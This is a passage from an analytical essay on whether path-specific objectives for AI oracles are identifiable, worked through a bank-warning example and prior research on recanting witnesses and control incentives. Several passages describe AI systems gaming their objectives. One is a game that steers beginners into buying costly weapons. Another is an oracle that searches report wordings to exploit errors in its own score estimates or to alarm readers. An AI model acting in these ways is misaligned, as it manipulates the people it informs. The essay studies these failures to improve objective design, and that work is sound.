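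Training directly on the path-specific score has the same problem, because the designer cannot observe the score in any week. If a depositor withdraws after a warning and her bank fails, the score is 10 if the bank would also have failed after the bulletin, and −2 otherwise. The designer sees only the actual failure and has to use a predictor to estimate what would have happened after the bulletin. The choice of predictor again depends on the unknown $s$.

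Sending the warning when $s$ is really 0.1 loses an average of 0.76 points a week compared with the bulletin, and sending the bulletin when $s$ is really 0.3 loses 0.20. Outside the score, every real warning still raises the bank's chance of failure by 20 percentage points. An assumption about $s$ that nobody can test would determine whether banks run that risk.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, offer some evidence that the problem arises for many sets of numbers. They simulated a treatment that acts through two successive mediators, the earlier of which is a recanting witness. They compared the original path-specific effects with a substitute that replaces one of the witness's conflicting values with a random draw. Across four scenarios and 320 numerical settings, the two versions disagreed about an effect's sign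 in 5 to 43 per cent of cases, and about which path mattered more in 15 to 56 per cent. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two responses, which nobody can observe. They deliberately studied settings in which the same path helps some people and harms others, so these percentages do not estimate how often the versions would disagree in practice.

### Why sums are an exception

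As in the hospital, data can determine a score that is the sum of a use term and an influence term, and the proof is short. Let $a$ be the depositor's action after the actual report $r$, with 1 for withdrawing and 0 for staying, and let $a'$ be her action after the default report $r_0$. Let $q(a,a')$ be the average score when the use route responds to $a$ and the influence route to $a'$. If $q(a,a')=g(a)+h(a')$, then

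$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[S]&=\sum_{a,a'}P\big(A(r)=a,\,A(r_0)=a'\big)\,[g(a)+h(a')]\\
&=\sum_a P\big(A(r)=a\big)\,g(a)+\sum_{a'}P\big(A(r_0)=a'\big)\,h(a').
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because summing the joint probability over one action leaves the probability of the other. Each sum now involves a single report, so experiments can determine both. The proof also works if $h$ depends on the wording of the report, as it does when the influence term measures accuracy.

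With only two possible actions, the same algebra shows what goes wrong for other scores. If $p$ is the chance of withdrawal after the actual report and $p_0$ the chance after the default, the average score is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[S]={}&p\,q(1,0)+p_0\,q(0,1)+(1-p-p_0)\,q(0,0)\\
&+s\,[q(1,1)-q(1,0)-q(0,1)+q(0,0)].
\end{aligned}$$

Only the last term contains $s$. The expression in square brackets measures the interaction between the two routes, or how much the value of a response on one route depends on the response on the other. It is zero when the value is a sum of separate contributions from each route. In the bank example it is $5.2-0.4-0+0=4.8$, the number that multiplied $s$ earlier. The stronger the interaction, the more the score depends on $s$, which experiments cannot measure.

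Removing the interaction creates a problem, however. Suppose the designer gave 3 points for any withdrawal and deducted 5 for any failure under the default. The warning would score $0.8\times3-0.32\times5=0.8$ and the bulletin $0.3\times3-0.32\times5=-0.7$. The deduction is the same for both reports, so the oracle would send whichever alarmed more depositors, even if its evidence showed that the bank was sound.

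Le and colleagues found the same exception in linear models. When the equation for the outcome has no term that multiplies the two mediators together, the original path-specific effects are identified and equal their substitutes. A similar result holds for outcomes built by multiplying factors, provided the analyst measures effects as ratios rather than differences.

They also describe a case in which an interaction does no harm because the treatment changes the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same background characteristics. If the warning made each depositor withdraw exactly one million pounds more than the bulletin would have, the designer could calculate what she would have withdrawn after one report from what she withdrew after the other. The designer could check that the distribution of withdrawals has the same shape after both reports, but not that each depositor would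 have the same rank in both. And when depositors can only withdraw or stay, a warning that raises the withdrawal rate from 30 to 80 per cent cannot have changed every depositor by the same amount.

### The dispute over cross-world independence

Even without a recanting witness, statisticians disagree about what they may assume when a quantity combines responses to two incompatible reports. Suppose the report goes separately to a small depositor, whose withdrawal cannot affect the bank, and to a large fund, whose withdrawal can. The designer keeps the edge to the depositor and cuts the edge to the fund. Neither has to respond to both reports, so there is no recanting witness. But the score still combines the depositor's response to the warning with the fund's response to the bulletin.

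This example uses the same payoffs and failure rates as before, and assumes that the warning makes the depositor withdraw half the time and the bulletin makes the fund withdraw half the time. If these two responses are independent, which statisticians call cross-world independence, the warning's score is $0.5\times(0.5\times5.2+0.5\times0.4)=1.4$.

Structural causal models with independent random terms (also called independent errors) imply this condition. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, express it in terms of responses. Each variable has a set of responses, one for every possible setting of its direct causes, and these sets are independent of one another. The fund and the depositor each have a set containing their own responses to both reports, so the depositor's response to the warning is independent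 of the fund's response to the bulletin.

Single-world models, which James Robins introduced, assume less because they require independence only among responses that could all occur together under one consistent set of interventions. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains that this restriction is appealing because experiments could in principle check every assumption in the model. Natural and path-specific effects, however, rest on assumptions that the paper says "cannot be empirically verified or guaranteed by any study design".

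Cross-world independence can fail without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose a rumour about the bank circulates in half of all weeks. After a bulletin, the fund withdraws exactly when it has heard the rumour, while the depositor decides for unrelated reasons. After a warning, the depositor withdraws exactly when she has heard the rumour, while the fund decides for unrelated reasons. Whichever report the designer sends to both, only one of them responds to the rumour, so their decisions look unrelated. But the depositor's response to a warning would always match the fund's response to a bulletin, so the warning's true score is $0.5\times5.2=2.6$, not 1.4. If the depositor instead withdrew after a warning exactly when there was no rumour, the score would be $0.5\times0.4=0.2$.

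Someone who favours independent errors can reply that the rumour is a hidden common cause, and that a graph without one was simply the wrong graph. This is a fair description of the example. However, the designer would normally detect a hidden common cause by looking for a correlation after randomising the report, and in this case there is no correlation to find. The case for independent errors has to come from knowledge of how the depositor and the fund make their decisions. Such knowledge may be quite good for a machine with separate parts, but it is harder to come by for people who read the same news. (Sending the warning to the depositor and the bulletin to the fund would settle the question, but only because it turns one report into two.)

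Independent errors are not enough in the case of the large depositor who can sink her own bank. They make her responses independent of the bank's, but they don't determine how her response to the warning relates to her response to the bulletin. This is why *Graphical models for mediation analysis* says that a witness requires untestable restrictions beyond those such models already contain. Both imaginary predictors had independent errors, and they still disagreed about $s$.

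If errors are independent, the failure rates of 0.6 and 0.2 apply equally to depositors whom both reports would alarm and to those whom only one would. A single-world model does not guarantee this. Without that guarantee, the possible scores for the warning run from 0.32 to 2.24, a range twice as wide as before. The extremes require some banks to fail if the depositor stays and survive if she withdraws, which is hard to believe. If a withdrawal never saves a bank, the range goes back to 0.80 to 1.76 and the formula $0.32+4.8s$ still holds. But $s$ is then the overlap only among banks whose survival depends on what the depositor does, and the designer cannot tell which banks those are.

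A score that rewards only accuracy avoids the dispute because it never combines people's responses to different reports, as scores that also reward benefit do. Hidden causes add a further difficulty. Malinsky and colleagues show that data can sometimes determine a path-specific effect averaged over a whole population, but not the same effect among cases with a particular observed feature. An oracle that chooses its report based on this week's evidence needs the effect among cases with that evidence.

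### Simulators and imperfect estimates

Farquhar and colleagues, whose objective over several steps faces the same difficulty, reply that further assumptions, such as independence between counterfactuals, can make it identifiable, and that a designer can adopt such assumptions in a simulated environment. Milder assumptions may at least give bounds. They add that even when the estimates are inaccurate, they remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part of the environment. (Their statement of the recanting-witness criterion contains a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, but their argument follows the correct version.)

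Simulator experiments can determine the objective's value for an agent that will act only in the simulator. The designer can run the depositor's program with the same random numbers after each report and count how often both runs end in a withdrawal. But if the simulator stands in for real depositors, the answer depends on how the programmer handled the random numbers. If the program gives each depositor one number and compares it with both thresholds, responses are monotone and the warning scores higher, at 1.76 against 1.56 for the bulletin. If it generates the number from the depositor's name and the text of the report, responses are independent and the bulletin scores higher, at 1.56 against 1.472 for the warning. Both simulators would match real records of withdrawals and failures equally well, and a programmer might choose between them without noticing that the choice mattered.

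One of Farquhar and colleagues' recipes for estimating the default state leads to a third answer. It draws the delicate state at random from its distribution under a default policy. In the bank example, each simulated bank would fail with probability 0.32, whatever its own depositor would have done. A withdrawal is then worth $0.32\times10-0.68\times2=1.84$, so the warning scores $0.8\times1.84=1.472$, the same as under independent responses. But the bulletin scores only $0.3\times1.84=0.552$, because even in a bulletin week the draw does not depend on whether the depositor withdrew, so the warning now wins easily. The recipe has changed the objective as well as estimating it, although a designer who checked only the warning's score would not notice.

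Bounds are more useful when they fall entirely on one side of the alternative's score. If the penalty for withdrawing from a surviving bank were 3 instead of 2, the warning would score between 0.20 and 1.24 and the bulletin 1.44. The bulletin would be better for every possible $s$, so the designer would not need to know which depositors overlap. With the original penalty, the bounds do not settle the choice. A cautious designer might still prefer the bulletin, since it can score at most 0.20 below the warning, while the warning can score as much as 0.76 below the bulletin. But the original objective does not include a rule for choosing when $s$ is unknown.

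The claim about incentives also holds in the example. Suppose the oracle could reword the warning so that it alarmed exactly the same depositors but also frightened the bank's other customers, whose reaction would make the bank certain to fail. The score would rise from 4.16 to 8 if nothing were cut, but would stay at $0.32+4.8s$ if the influence route were cut. With that route cut, the oracle therefore gains nothing by causing extra failures, whatever value of $s$ the designer has assumed.

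Removing that incentive does not make the oracle's choices correct, and searching through many possible reports can make the errors worse. Suppose a hundred wordings of the warning each alarm 80 per cent of depositors and each have a true overlap of 0.24 with the bulletin. Every wording then has a true score of 1.472, so the oracle ought to send the bulletin. If the designer's estimates of the overlap are off by up to 0.03 in either direction, some wording will probably have an estimate close to 0.27 and an apparent score of about 1.62, and the oracle will send that one. The results look the same whether the estimate was right or wrong, so the designer could go on sending the warning indefinitely, whereas in an ordinary prediction problem disappointing results would eventually reveal the overestimate.

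## When the objective has no definite meaning

The designer in the bank example does not know how many depositors both reports would alarm, but that number has a definite value within the structural causal model. Someone who knew every function and random term in the model could count those depositors and calculate the warning's score. The objective is therefore well defined, and the only problem is that no experiment can determine its value.

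An objective is ill-defined when even this well-informed person could not work out the score without first asking the designer what the objective was supposed to mean. Extra assumptions and bounds can help when a quantity is unknown, but an ill-defined objective has no true value yet for an assumption to match or for bounds to contain. The designer has to finish defining the objective, and different definitions can favour different reports.

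### When withdrawing the money drains the bank

In the bank example, the designer wants to reward protecting the depositor's savings but not draining the bank's reserves. But the same withdrawal does both, since her savings are safe only because they are no longer in the bank. If nothing but the warning would alarm her, the score depends on how she would fare if she had her money in hand and the same money were still in the bank.

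The equations allow this but do not specify where the extra money comes from. A central bank might lend the bank the missing amount, or an insurer might pay the depositor while her deposit stayed where it was. Other customers would probably react differently to the two events, so the bank's chance of failure could differ too.

The score can also depend on how the designer draws the graph. Suppose the instruction is to ignore every effect that passes through the bank's reserves. In one graph, the withdrawal has separate edges to her savings and to the reserves, and only the reserves affect whether the bank fails. Holding the reserves at their default value gives the score calculated earlier, between 0.80 and 1.76 for the warning. In another graph, the withdrawal affects the reserves, which affect both the bank's survival and her savings, since her money is safe once it has left. Holding the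 reserves at their default value then also removes her benefit, and the warning scores 1.56, the same as the bulletin. Both graphs predict the same result for every experiment on reports and withdrawals, so knowing how each depositor would respond to each report would not show which score the designer wanted.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) proposes that questions about causal pathways should refer to components of the cause that somebody could, at least in principle, deliver separately. This condition would rule out many such puzzles. The paper's main example, adapted from one of Pearl's, is a trial that recorded who gave up smoking, who developed high blood pressure and who later had a heart attack. Researchers want to know how common heart attacks would be if people smoked but had the blood pressure of non-smokers. The nested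 counterfactual for this is $Y(a=1,M(a=0))$, where $a$ is 1 for smoking, $M$ is blood pressure and $Y$ is a heart attack. It is a cross-world quantity, so no experiment on smoking and blood pressure corresponds to it.

Nicotine-free cigarettes would make the experiment possible. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has a non-smoker's blood pressure together with all the other effects of smoking. If $n$ and $o$ stand for exposure to nicotine and to the other components,

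$$Y(a=1,M(a=0))=Y(n=0,o=1).$$

The right side describes a person smoking one kind of cigarette. Researchers could run that trial, and it could prove their earlier estimate wrong. However, the components have to be real. An analyst can always define two variables that both equal smoking status and call them components, but no trial could set them to different values.

Components need not be physical ingredients. In another of the paper's examples, patients in a trial of a river blindness drug have access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects, while people outside the trial have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The direct effect concerns people who decide for themselves whether to take the drug, as outsiders do, but also have the clinic. An aid organisation could measure this effect by opening a clinic for outsiders, but Robins and colleagues add that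 these people would have to decide about the drug before hearing of the clinic, because knowing about it might change their decision.

The approach helps less when there is a recanting witness. Suppose nicotine and the other components both affect how much a person exercises, and exercise affects both blood pressure and the heart. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still produce a clear result, but participants would be responding to the new mixture, so the amount they exercise might not match what it would be if they were ordinary smokers or non-smokers. The path-specific effect depends on those two amounts, so the trial would measure something else. Robins and colleagues show that their approach and the nested-counterfactual one are closely linked unless there is a recanting witness. When there is one, further interventions on the variables in the graph would not determine the path-specific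 effect either.

A written warning has the same difficulty. A designer could split it into a sentence about the bank's accounts and a sentence about what depositors stand to lose, and send either one alone. But the depositor forms a single view from whatever she reads, so she may respond to half a warning differently than to the whole warning or to the bulletin. On the interventionist view, a score that keeps her benefit and removes her effect on the bank therefore has no empirical content unless the designer can find a separate channel for each.

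### Pearl's reply

In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) argues that a counterfactual can have a definite meaning even when nobody can carry out the intervention it describes. He is answering critics who object to talk of the effect of a variable that nobody can set directly, such as a person's cholesterol level. Pearl calls the expression for such an effect "perfectly well-defined" whenever the variable belongs to a causal model, because one can calculate the effect by replacing the variable's equation with a constant.

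The same dispute arises over obesity. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) treats obesity as a factor that has real consequences but does not fit an experimentalist idea of causation. Critics argue that two ways of lowering someone's body mass index to the same level could lead to different risks of death. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), Pearl replies that this confuses the condition "had her index been lower" with a practical means of lowering it. Practical means tend to have side effects that researchers must allow for in their estimates, but the definition of the counterfactual does not involve them. By this reasoning, the score for the bank needs no account of a central bank or an insurer. It holds the bank's response at its default value, and the model gives the result.

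Pearl also argues that such quantities are useful because they help predict the effects of actions people can take. In his example, a new diet changes some variable $X$ by an amount $a$, and each unit of $X$ changes life expectancy by $b$. If the relationships are linear and the diet works only through $X$, its effect is $ab$. Nobody can set $X$ directly, so $b$ is purely theoretical, but with suitable scaling it is an upper bound on what the diet can achieve.

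This second argument is weaker for a score with a recanting witness. In the bank example, two predictors can give different values for the share of depositors whom both reports would alarm, yet make the same predictions for every experiment on reports, withdrawals and failures. So the share does not help predict the effects of any of those actions. It might help with some action the model leaves out, but the designer would have to specify that action.

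Pearl's first argument also assumes the model has already been chosen. Each of the two graphs of the bank's reserves defines an unambiguous score, but replacing equations within a graph cannot show which graph to use. Farquhar and colleagues list this choice as an obstacle to using their method. A designer has to decide what the variables are, and in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality".

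### How finely to divide the reader's mind

A person's state of mind is even harder to divide than a balance sheet. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with the warning that an agent might systematically influence a variable that has mutual information with its utility, even if it has no incentive to do so. Two variables have mutual information when learning one gives some information about the other.

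Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A beginner who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the fight, and buy one. To discourage the game from arranging such matches for that purpose, the designer scores each match by what the beginner would have bought if the match could change her knowledge of how to play but not her ranking of the weapons.

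In the first version, the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. The beginner learns that swords are useful in both cases, but the flashy sword also distorts her ranking. With her original ranking restored, she would consider the two swords equally good and buy the cheaper one. The game therefore gains nothing by showing her the flashy one, as intended.

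The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Losing to a mace teaches the beginner how to fight with one and also convinces her that maces are better. These two changes always occur together, so the game has no record of a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the weapons as before. The score now depends on what such a player would buy. One predictor that fits the records assumes that players buy the weapon they rank highest, and forecasts that she would buy the longsword. Another fits equally well but assumes that players buy the weapon they have learned to use, and forecasts that she would buy the mace. With the second predictor, restoring her original ranking doesn't change the forecast, and the game goes on promoting the mace.

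More data might include a few players with the missing combination, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is more powerful and buys the mace for its looks. The program might then choose every beginner's opponent based on how this one artist behaves.

So far the problem is missing data, since there could be a fact about what such a player would buy. But the description is also incomplete, because "knowledge" and "ranking" overlap. Suppose practice has made the beginner better with a mace than with a sword. If her ranking is her opinion of which weapon is stronger in anybody's hands, restoring it produces a player who thinks the weapons are equally strong but knows she fights better with a mace, so she might well buy the mace. If her ranking is her opinion of which weapon is better for her, restoring it gives her no reason to pay extra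 for the mace, and she buys the longsword. Knowing everything about the player would not tell us which ranking the designer meant.

Armstrong and Gorman trace the difficulty to the phrase "everything else being equal", and compare it to a partial derivative, which has a meaning only if one knows what the other variables are. For example, a rectangle of width $x$ and height $y$ has area $xy$. If the width grows while the height stays fixed, the area grows at rate $y$. If the perimeter stays fixed instead, the height shrinks as fast as the width grows, and the area changes at rate $y-x$. How the area changes with the width, everything else being equal, therefore depends on what "everything else" includes. The phrase had a definite meaning in the example of the two swords because the beginner's knowledge was the same after either match.

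The same problem can arise with a bank depositor. A designer might want the oracle to inform the depositor about the bank's finances without making her more afraid that other people will withdraw. But if a run could make the bank fail, her opinion of its prospects includes what she expects other depositors to do. Keeping her new opinion of the bank's prospects while restoring her earlier expectations about the other depositors therefore has no single meaning.

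Everitt, one of the researchers whose design Armstrong and Gorman criticised, agreed that removing a control incentive does not make a variable safe from influence, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors renamed the concept an *instrumental* control incentive, to distinguish control as a means to a goal from control as a side effect. This fairly describes what the design offers, but it does not answer the whole objection, because a game whose predictor relies on knowledge chooses the same opponent as a deliberately manipulative one would.

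Holtman, who had proposed a similar design, defended the basic idea with the example of a website that suggests five posts in a row to a visitor, who leaves as soon as she ignores one. She follows a link to a post about cats half the time and a link to one about pandas 40 per cent of the time, but once she has read one panda post, she follows every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get $0.4\times5=2$ clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. A program that ignores the change in her tastes calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows her cats. The designer can easily specify what to ignore in this example because her tastes change in only one way.

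Holtman objected that Armstrong and Gorman's graph gives the match only two routes to a purchase, through knowledge and ranking. An opponent might also steal the player's possessions so that she has to replace them. Holtman would add a direct arrow for such effects and another between knowledge and ranking. If necessary, he would then also hold her knowledge at its original value. He accepted that continuing in this way would leave the program less and less able to raise purchases, and that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

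Redrawing the graph also changes the result of the recanting-witness criterion. If the graph has a single node for the beginner's state of mind, the designer cannot cut the ranking without cutting the knowledge. If knowledge and ranking have separate nodes with no arrow between them, there is no recanting witness. Adding Holtman's arrow from knowledge to ranking makes knowledge a recanting witness, because the purchase has to respond to her real knowledge while the default ranking depends on her default knowledge. Holtman observed that one can replace a path through a node with a single arrow and still make equivalent predictions, so the number of nodes reflects a choice about the level of detail. Although the predictions stay equivalent, a path-specific score can change with that choice.

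For an oracle, holding the reader's whole state of mind at its default would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to distinguish her knowledge from her fear. But the oracle would then be scored only on accuracy.

### Silence as a default report

A score for accuracy alone still requires a default report. The obvious choice is no report, which can mean several different situations. Suppose that 5 per cent of the depositors in the bank example would panic if the oracle had never existed, 30 per cent would panic after a routine bulletin, and 60 per cent would panic if the oracle issued nothing one week after years of weekly reports. With the failure rates used before, the bank's chance of failing is 22 per cent without an oracle, 32 per cent after the bulletin and 44 per cent after the unexplained silence. Each figure is a correct forecast for one sense of "without a report", and the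 designer has to choose which sense to use.

Silence can also reassure people. Imagine that the hospital's oracle sends a message only when it expects a bad week, and that it does so before 90 per cent of bad weeks and 10 per cent of other weeks. If 20 per cent of all weeks are bad, the chance of a bad week after silence is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.9}\approx0.027.$$

A manager who knows the oracle's record can treat silence as a forecast of a quiet week and send staff on leave. If she knows that the operators instead withhold messages at random, she learns nothing about illness from silence, and the chance remains 20 per cent. Armstrong and Gorman similarly recommend basing counterfactuals in general on a random future event that is independent of the AI's present decisions.

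Random silence only partly solves the problem, because its effect can change during training. Farquhar and colleagues define their objective for any default action, but note that some defaults give more useful comparisons than others. They also require the default not to depend on the agent's current policy, so standard proofs that training converges still apply. Silence seems to meet this requirement because it is the same action whatever the oracle's policy, but its effect on experienced readers depends on the reports they are used to receiving. A manager who relies on accurate forecasts may react more strongly to a missing one than a manager who has learned to ignore them.

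Readers may also react to the mere existence of a forecast. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people behave differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice, even if they cannot see the prediction. They ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about prediction and rational choice. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take box B alone. Their choice could no longer change what was in box B, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking box B alone.

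The first two studies compared the AI with a random device that filled the box under the same payoffs. The third used hypothetical stories with a similar structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work.

| Study | Participants | Who or what made the prediction | Share who gave up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI | 41.0% |
| | | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2 | 601 | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
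| | | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| | | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 3 | 303 | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |
| | | No prediction | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In the third study, human experts had a somewhat larger effect than the AI, so the effect is not unique to machines. Naito and Shirado put the loss at 10.7 to 42.9 per cent of earnings, depending on what the AI predicted, compared with a group in which everyone takes both boxes. The AI accounts for only part of that loss, since some people gave up the dollar even with a random device.

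In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. The supposed AI always predicted box B alone for half of them and both boxes for the others. In the second group, fewer people took box B alone as the rounds went on, but 30.6 per cent still did so in the last round. The predictions never changed, but the share that were correct rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, so someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the AI was improving.

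Naito and Shirado suggest that many participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If the AI is right with probability $p$, then by this reasoning box B alone has an expected value of $3p$ dollars and both boxes have an expected value of $1+3(1-p)$, so taking box B alone is better when $p$ is above two thirds. But participants in the second study expected the AI to be right only about 62 or 63 per cent of the time on average, and this expectation did not differ significantly between those who took one box and those who took both. A few wrote that they had instead tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict. The evidence that people's choices changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

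The participants were in roughly the position of people whose oracle has made a forecast and hidden it, as a counterfactual oracle does by default. The results are a reason to doubt that a hidden forecast has the same effect as no oracle, but they do not test this directly. No AI made a real prediction in any of the studies. More importantly, the supposed prediction determined what the participants could win, whereas a hidden forecast of admissions does not change what a manager gains by opening a ward. The stories without a prediction also lacked the rule that tied the reward to it, so comparing the two kinds of story does not isolate the effect of the predictor. A closer test would give two groups of readers the same payoffs and tell only one group that a sealed forecast existed.

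A designer can make the default definite by choosing a message that the hospital sends in randomly selected weeks to readers who know about the random selection. The accuracy score then refers to admissions after these readers receive that message. Because they have experience with the oracle, the score does not estimate admissions in a hospital that has never had one.

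## Replacing the objective with one that data can determine

When a score has a recanting witness, the designer can replace it with one that experiments can determine. In the bank example, the unknown was the share of depositors who would be alarmed by both the warning and the bulletin. Some substitutes don't depend on that share, while others allow for every value it could take.

### Drawing the default response at random

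The most popular substitute is the random-draw objective. It replaces the depositor's own default response with a random draw from the distribution of default responses. She responds to the real report as before, but her bank responds to whatever some other depositor, picked at random, would have done after the bulletin. With $q(a,a')$ as the average score when she takes action $a$ and her bank responds to action $a'$, the objective for a report $r$ is

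$$\sum_{a,a'}P\big(A(r)=a\big)\,P\big(A(r_0)=a'\big)\,q(a,a').$$

This formula replaces the joint probability of the two actions in the original score with a product. An experiment that sends each depositor one report can supply both factors.

In the bank example, the draw makes every withdrawal worth 1.84, which gives the scores calculated earlier, 1.472 for the warning and 0.552 for the bulletin. The bulletin loses its original 1.56 because the draw breaks the link between a depositor's withdrawal and her own bank's failure. In general, if the report alarms a share $p$ of depositors, the default alarms $p_0$ and both would alarm $s$, the original score exceeds the substitute by

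$$4.8\,(s-p\,p_0).$$

For the warning, this difference lies between −0.672 and 0.288. For the bulletin, it is $4.8\times(0.3-0.09)=1.008$, which is enough to make the warning look much better.

If the designer tried to avoid this by keeping the bulletin's known score of 1.56 and using random draws only for other reports, a bulletin with one comma moved would score 0.552, even if every depositor reacted to it exactly as they did to the original.

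Under the random-draw objective, the oracle still responds to evidence. If $f$ is the chance that the bank fails under the draw, a withdrawal is worth $12f-2$. The oracle therefore does best by alarming as many depositors as it can when $f$ is above one sixth, and as few as it can when $f$ is lower. It gains nothing by weakening the bank. However, this objective depends only on how many depositors are alarmed, whereas the original also depends on which ones.

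The scores also depend on what the designer has recorded about depositors. In the earlier example, half of them read the financial press. If the designer draws default responses separately for readers and non-readers, the warning scores 1.76, which is its true original score, and the bulletin scores 0.984. A designer with no record of who reads the press would get 1.472 and 0.552 for the same depositors and banks.

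Some designers may prefer the random-draw score because the original 1.56 includes credit for withdrawals that helped make the banks fail. That is a reason to adopt the random-draw score as an objective in its own right, but it does not make 0.552 a good estimate of 1.56.

### Three baselines for the bank

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of estimating the default state, which lead to different scores for the bank. If the default policy is to always send the bulletin, their policy baseline is the random-draw objective.

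Their state baseline depends on how the bank usually behaves. The designer might take this from past records, but if half of the past reports were warnings, the recorded failure rate is 42 per cent. Failures caused by earlier warnings then count as evidence for new warnings. Under the fixed-state baseline, the bank is treated as staying open because it is open when the oracle reports, so every withdrawal counts as one from a surviving bank and carries a 2-point penalty.

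| Objective | Value of a withdrawal | Warning | Bulletin | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Depends on the depositor | 0.80 to 1.76 | 1.56 | Unknown |
| Policy baseline | 1.84 | 1.472 | 0.552 | Warning |
| State baseline from mixed records | 3.04 | 2.432 | 0.912 | Warning |
| Fixed state | −2 | −1.6 | −0.6 | Bulletin |

An oracle with the fixed-state baseline would never send a warning, however strong its evidence. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this baseline only where they expect relatively little change, but a forecast of bank failure is useful because the bank may change.

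The choice of baseline mattered much less in their simulated recommender. The policy baseline recommended articles at random, the state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step, and the fixed baseline kept users' initial preferences. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others.

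### Effects that no individual experiences

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, raises a more basic objection to random draws. He argues that a measure of a mediated effect should be zero whenever no individual has such an effect, and calls this the sharp null criterion. An individual has a mediated effect if changing the exposure changes that person's mediator, and the change in the mediator changes that person's outcome.

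Miles proved that random-draw effects can fail this test when there is a recanting witness. His counterexample has two kinds of people. For the first kind, the exposure changes the mediator, but the mediator does not affect the outcome. For the second, the mediator affects the outcome, but the exposure does not change the mediator. Nobody has a mediated effect, yet a random draw can give people of the second kind mediator values that came from the first. With a yes-or-no outcome, the measured effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4. Miles also tried drawing the mediator separately within each value of the witness, but this did not solve the problem.

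In his setting the analyst draws a mediator that comes after the witness, but drawing the witness itself can cause a similar failure. Suppose a bank fails exactly when its depositor withdraws, and the bulletin alarms half of depositors while the warning alarms only the other half. Everyone who withdraws after the warning would have stayed after the bulletin, so the warning never gets anyone out of a bank that would have failed by default. Under the original objective, the warning scores $0.5\times(-2)=-1$ and the bulletin scores $0.5\times10=5$. Under the random-draw objective, half of the banks fail regardless of who withdraws, so a withdrawal is worth 4 on average and both reports score 2.

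VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of objection. Miles quotes their reply that a random-draw effect would appear without a natural one only in "extremely unusual settings." The exposure would have to affect the mediator in one set of people, and the mediator would have to affect the outcome in an entirely different set. Miles answers that excluding such cases requires an added assumption. One such assumption restores the sharp null criterion but still allows the random-draw effect to have the wrong sign when every individual's effect points the same way. Most of the assumptions that solve the problem also make the natural effect identifiable, in which case the random-draw effect has no clear advantage.

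The reply is reasonable for a medical study of one treatment that researchers chose for other reasons. It is less reassuring for an oracle that searches thousands of wordings for the highest score, because the search favours any wording whose score on the substitute is too high.

### Recanting twins

Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, constructed a substitute that meets a version of the sharp null criterion for each path. It also uses a random draw, which later papers call the witness's recanting twin, but it keeps the same draw on both sides of a comparison. For the use route in the bank example, let $S(a,a')$ be the score when the depositor takes action $a$ and the bank responds to action $a'$, and let $T(r_0)$ be a random draw from the bulletin responses. The twin effect of replacing the bulletin with the warning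 is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(A(r),T(r_0))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[S(A(r_0),T(r_0))\big].$$

Only the depositor's real action differs between the two terms. If changing the report affects nobody along the use route, the terms are equal for every depositor and the effect is zero.

The reverse does not hold. In the population where each report alarms the opposite half, the twin effect is $2-2=0$, although the warning lowers the original score from 5 to −1. In the main bank example, the twin effect is $1.472-0.552=0.92$. The difference between the original scores is between −0.76 and 0.20, so the twin effect is larger than the original difference could be. If depositors respond to the two reports independently, the original difference is −0.088 and the twin effect has the wrong sign.

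Le and colleagues explain that the two kinds of effect are sure to have the same sign only when the effect along the path has the same sign for everybody. The bank example does not meet this condition, even if the warning alarms everyone the bulletin would alarm, because withdrawing helps a depositor whose bank is going to fail but costs her money if the bank survives.

Their simulations, which covered cases where the condition fails, give some idea of how often the signs differ. With a continuous mediator, the twin and original effects had opposite signs in 8.1 to 27.5 per cent of settings for the path that goes straight from the witness to the outcome, and in 18.4 to 36.7 per cent for the path that continues through the second mediator. The ranking of the paths differed in 37.5 to 59.7 per cent of settings. (The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 56 per cent, which does not match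 its results.) Ranking disagreements became more common as the correlation between a person's two responses became more negative. When the witness and the outcome were both binary, the signs differed fairly often, but the effects were typically less than 0.05 apart.

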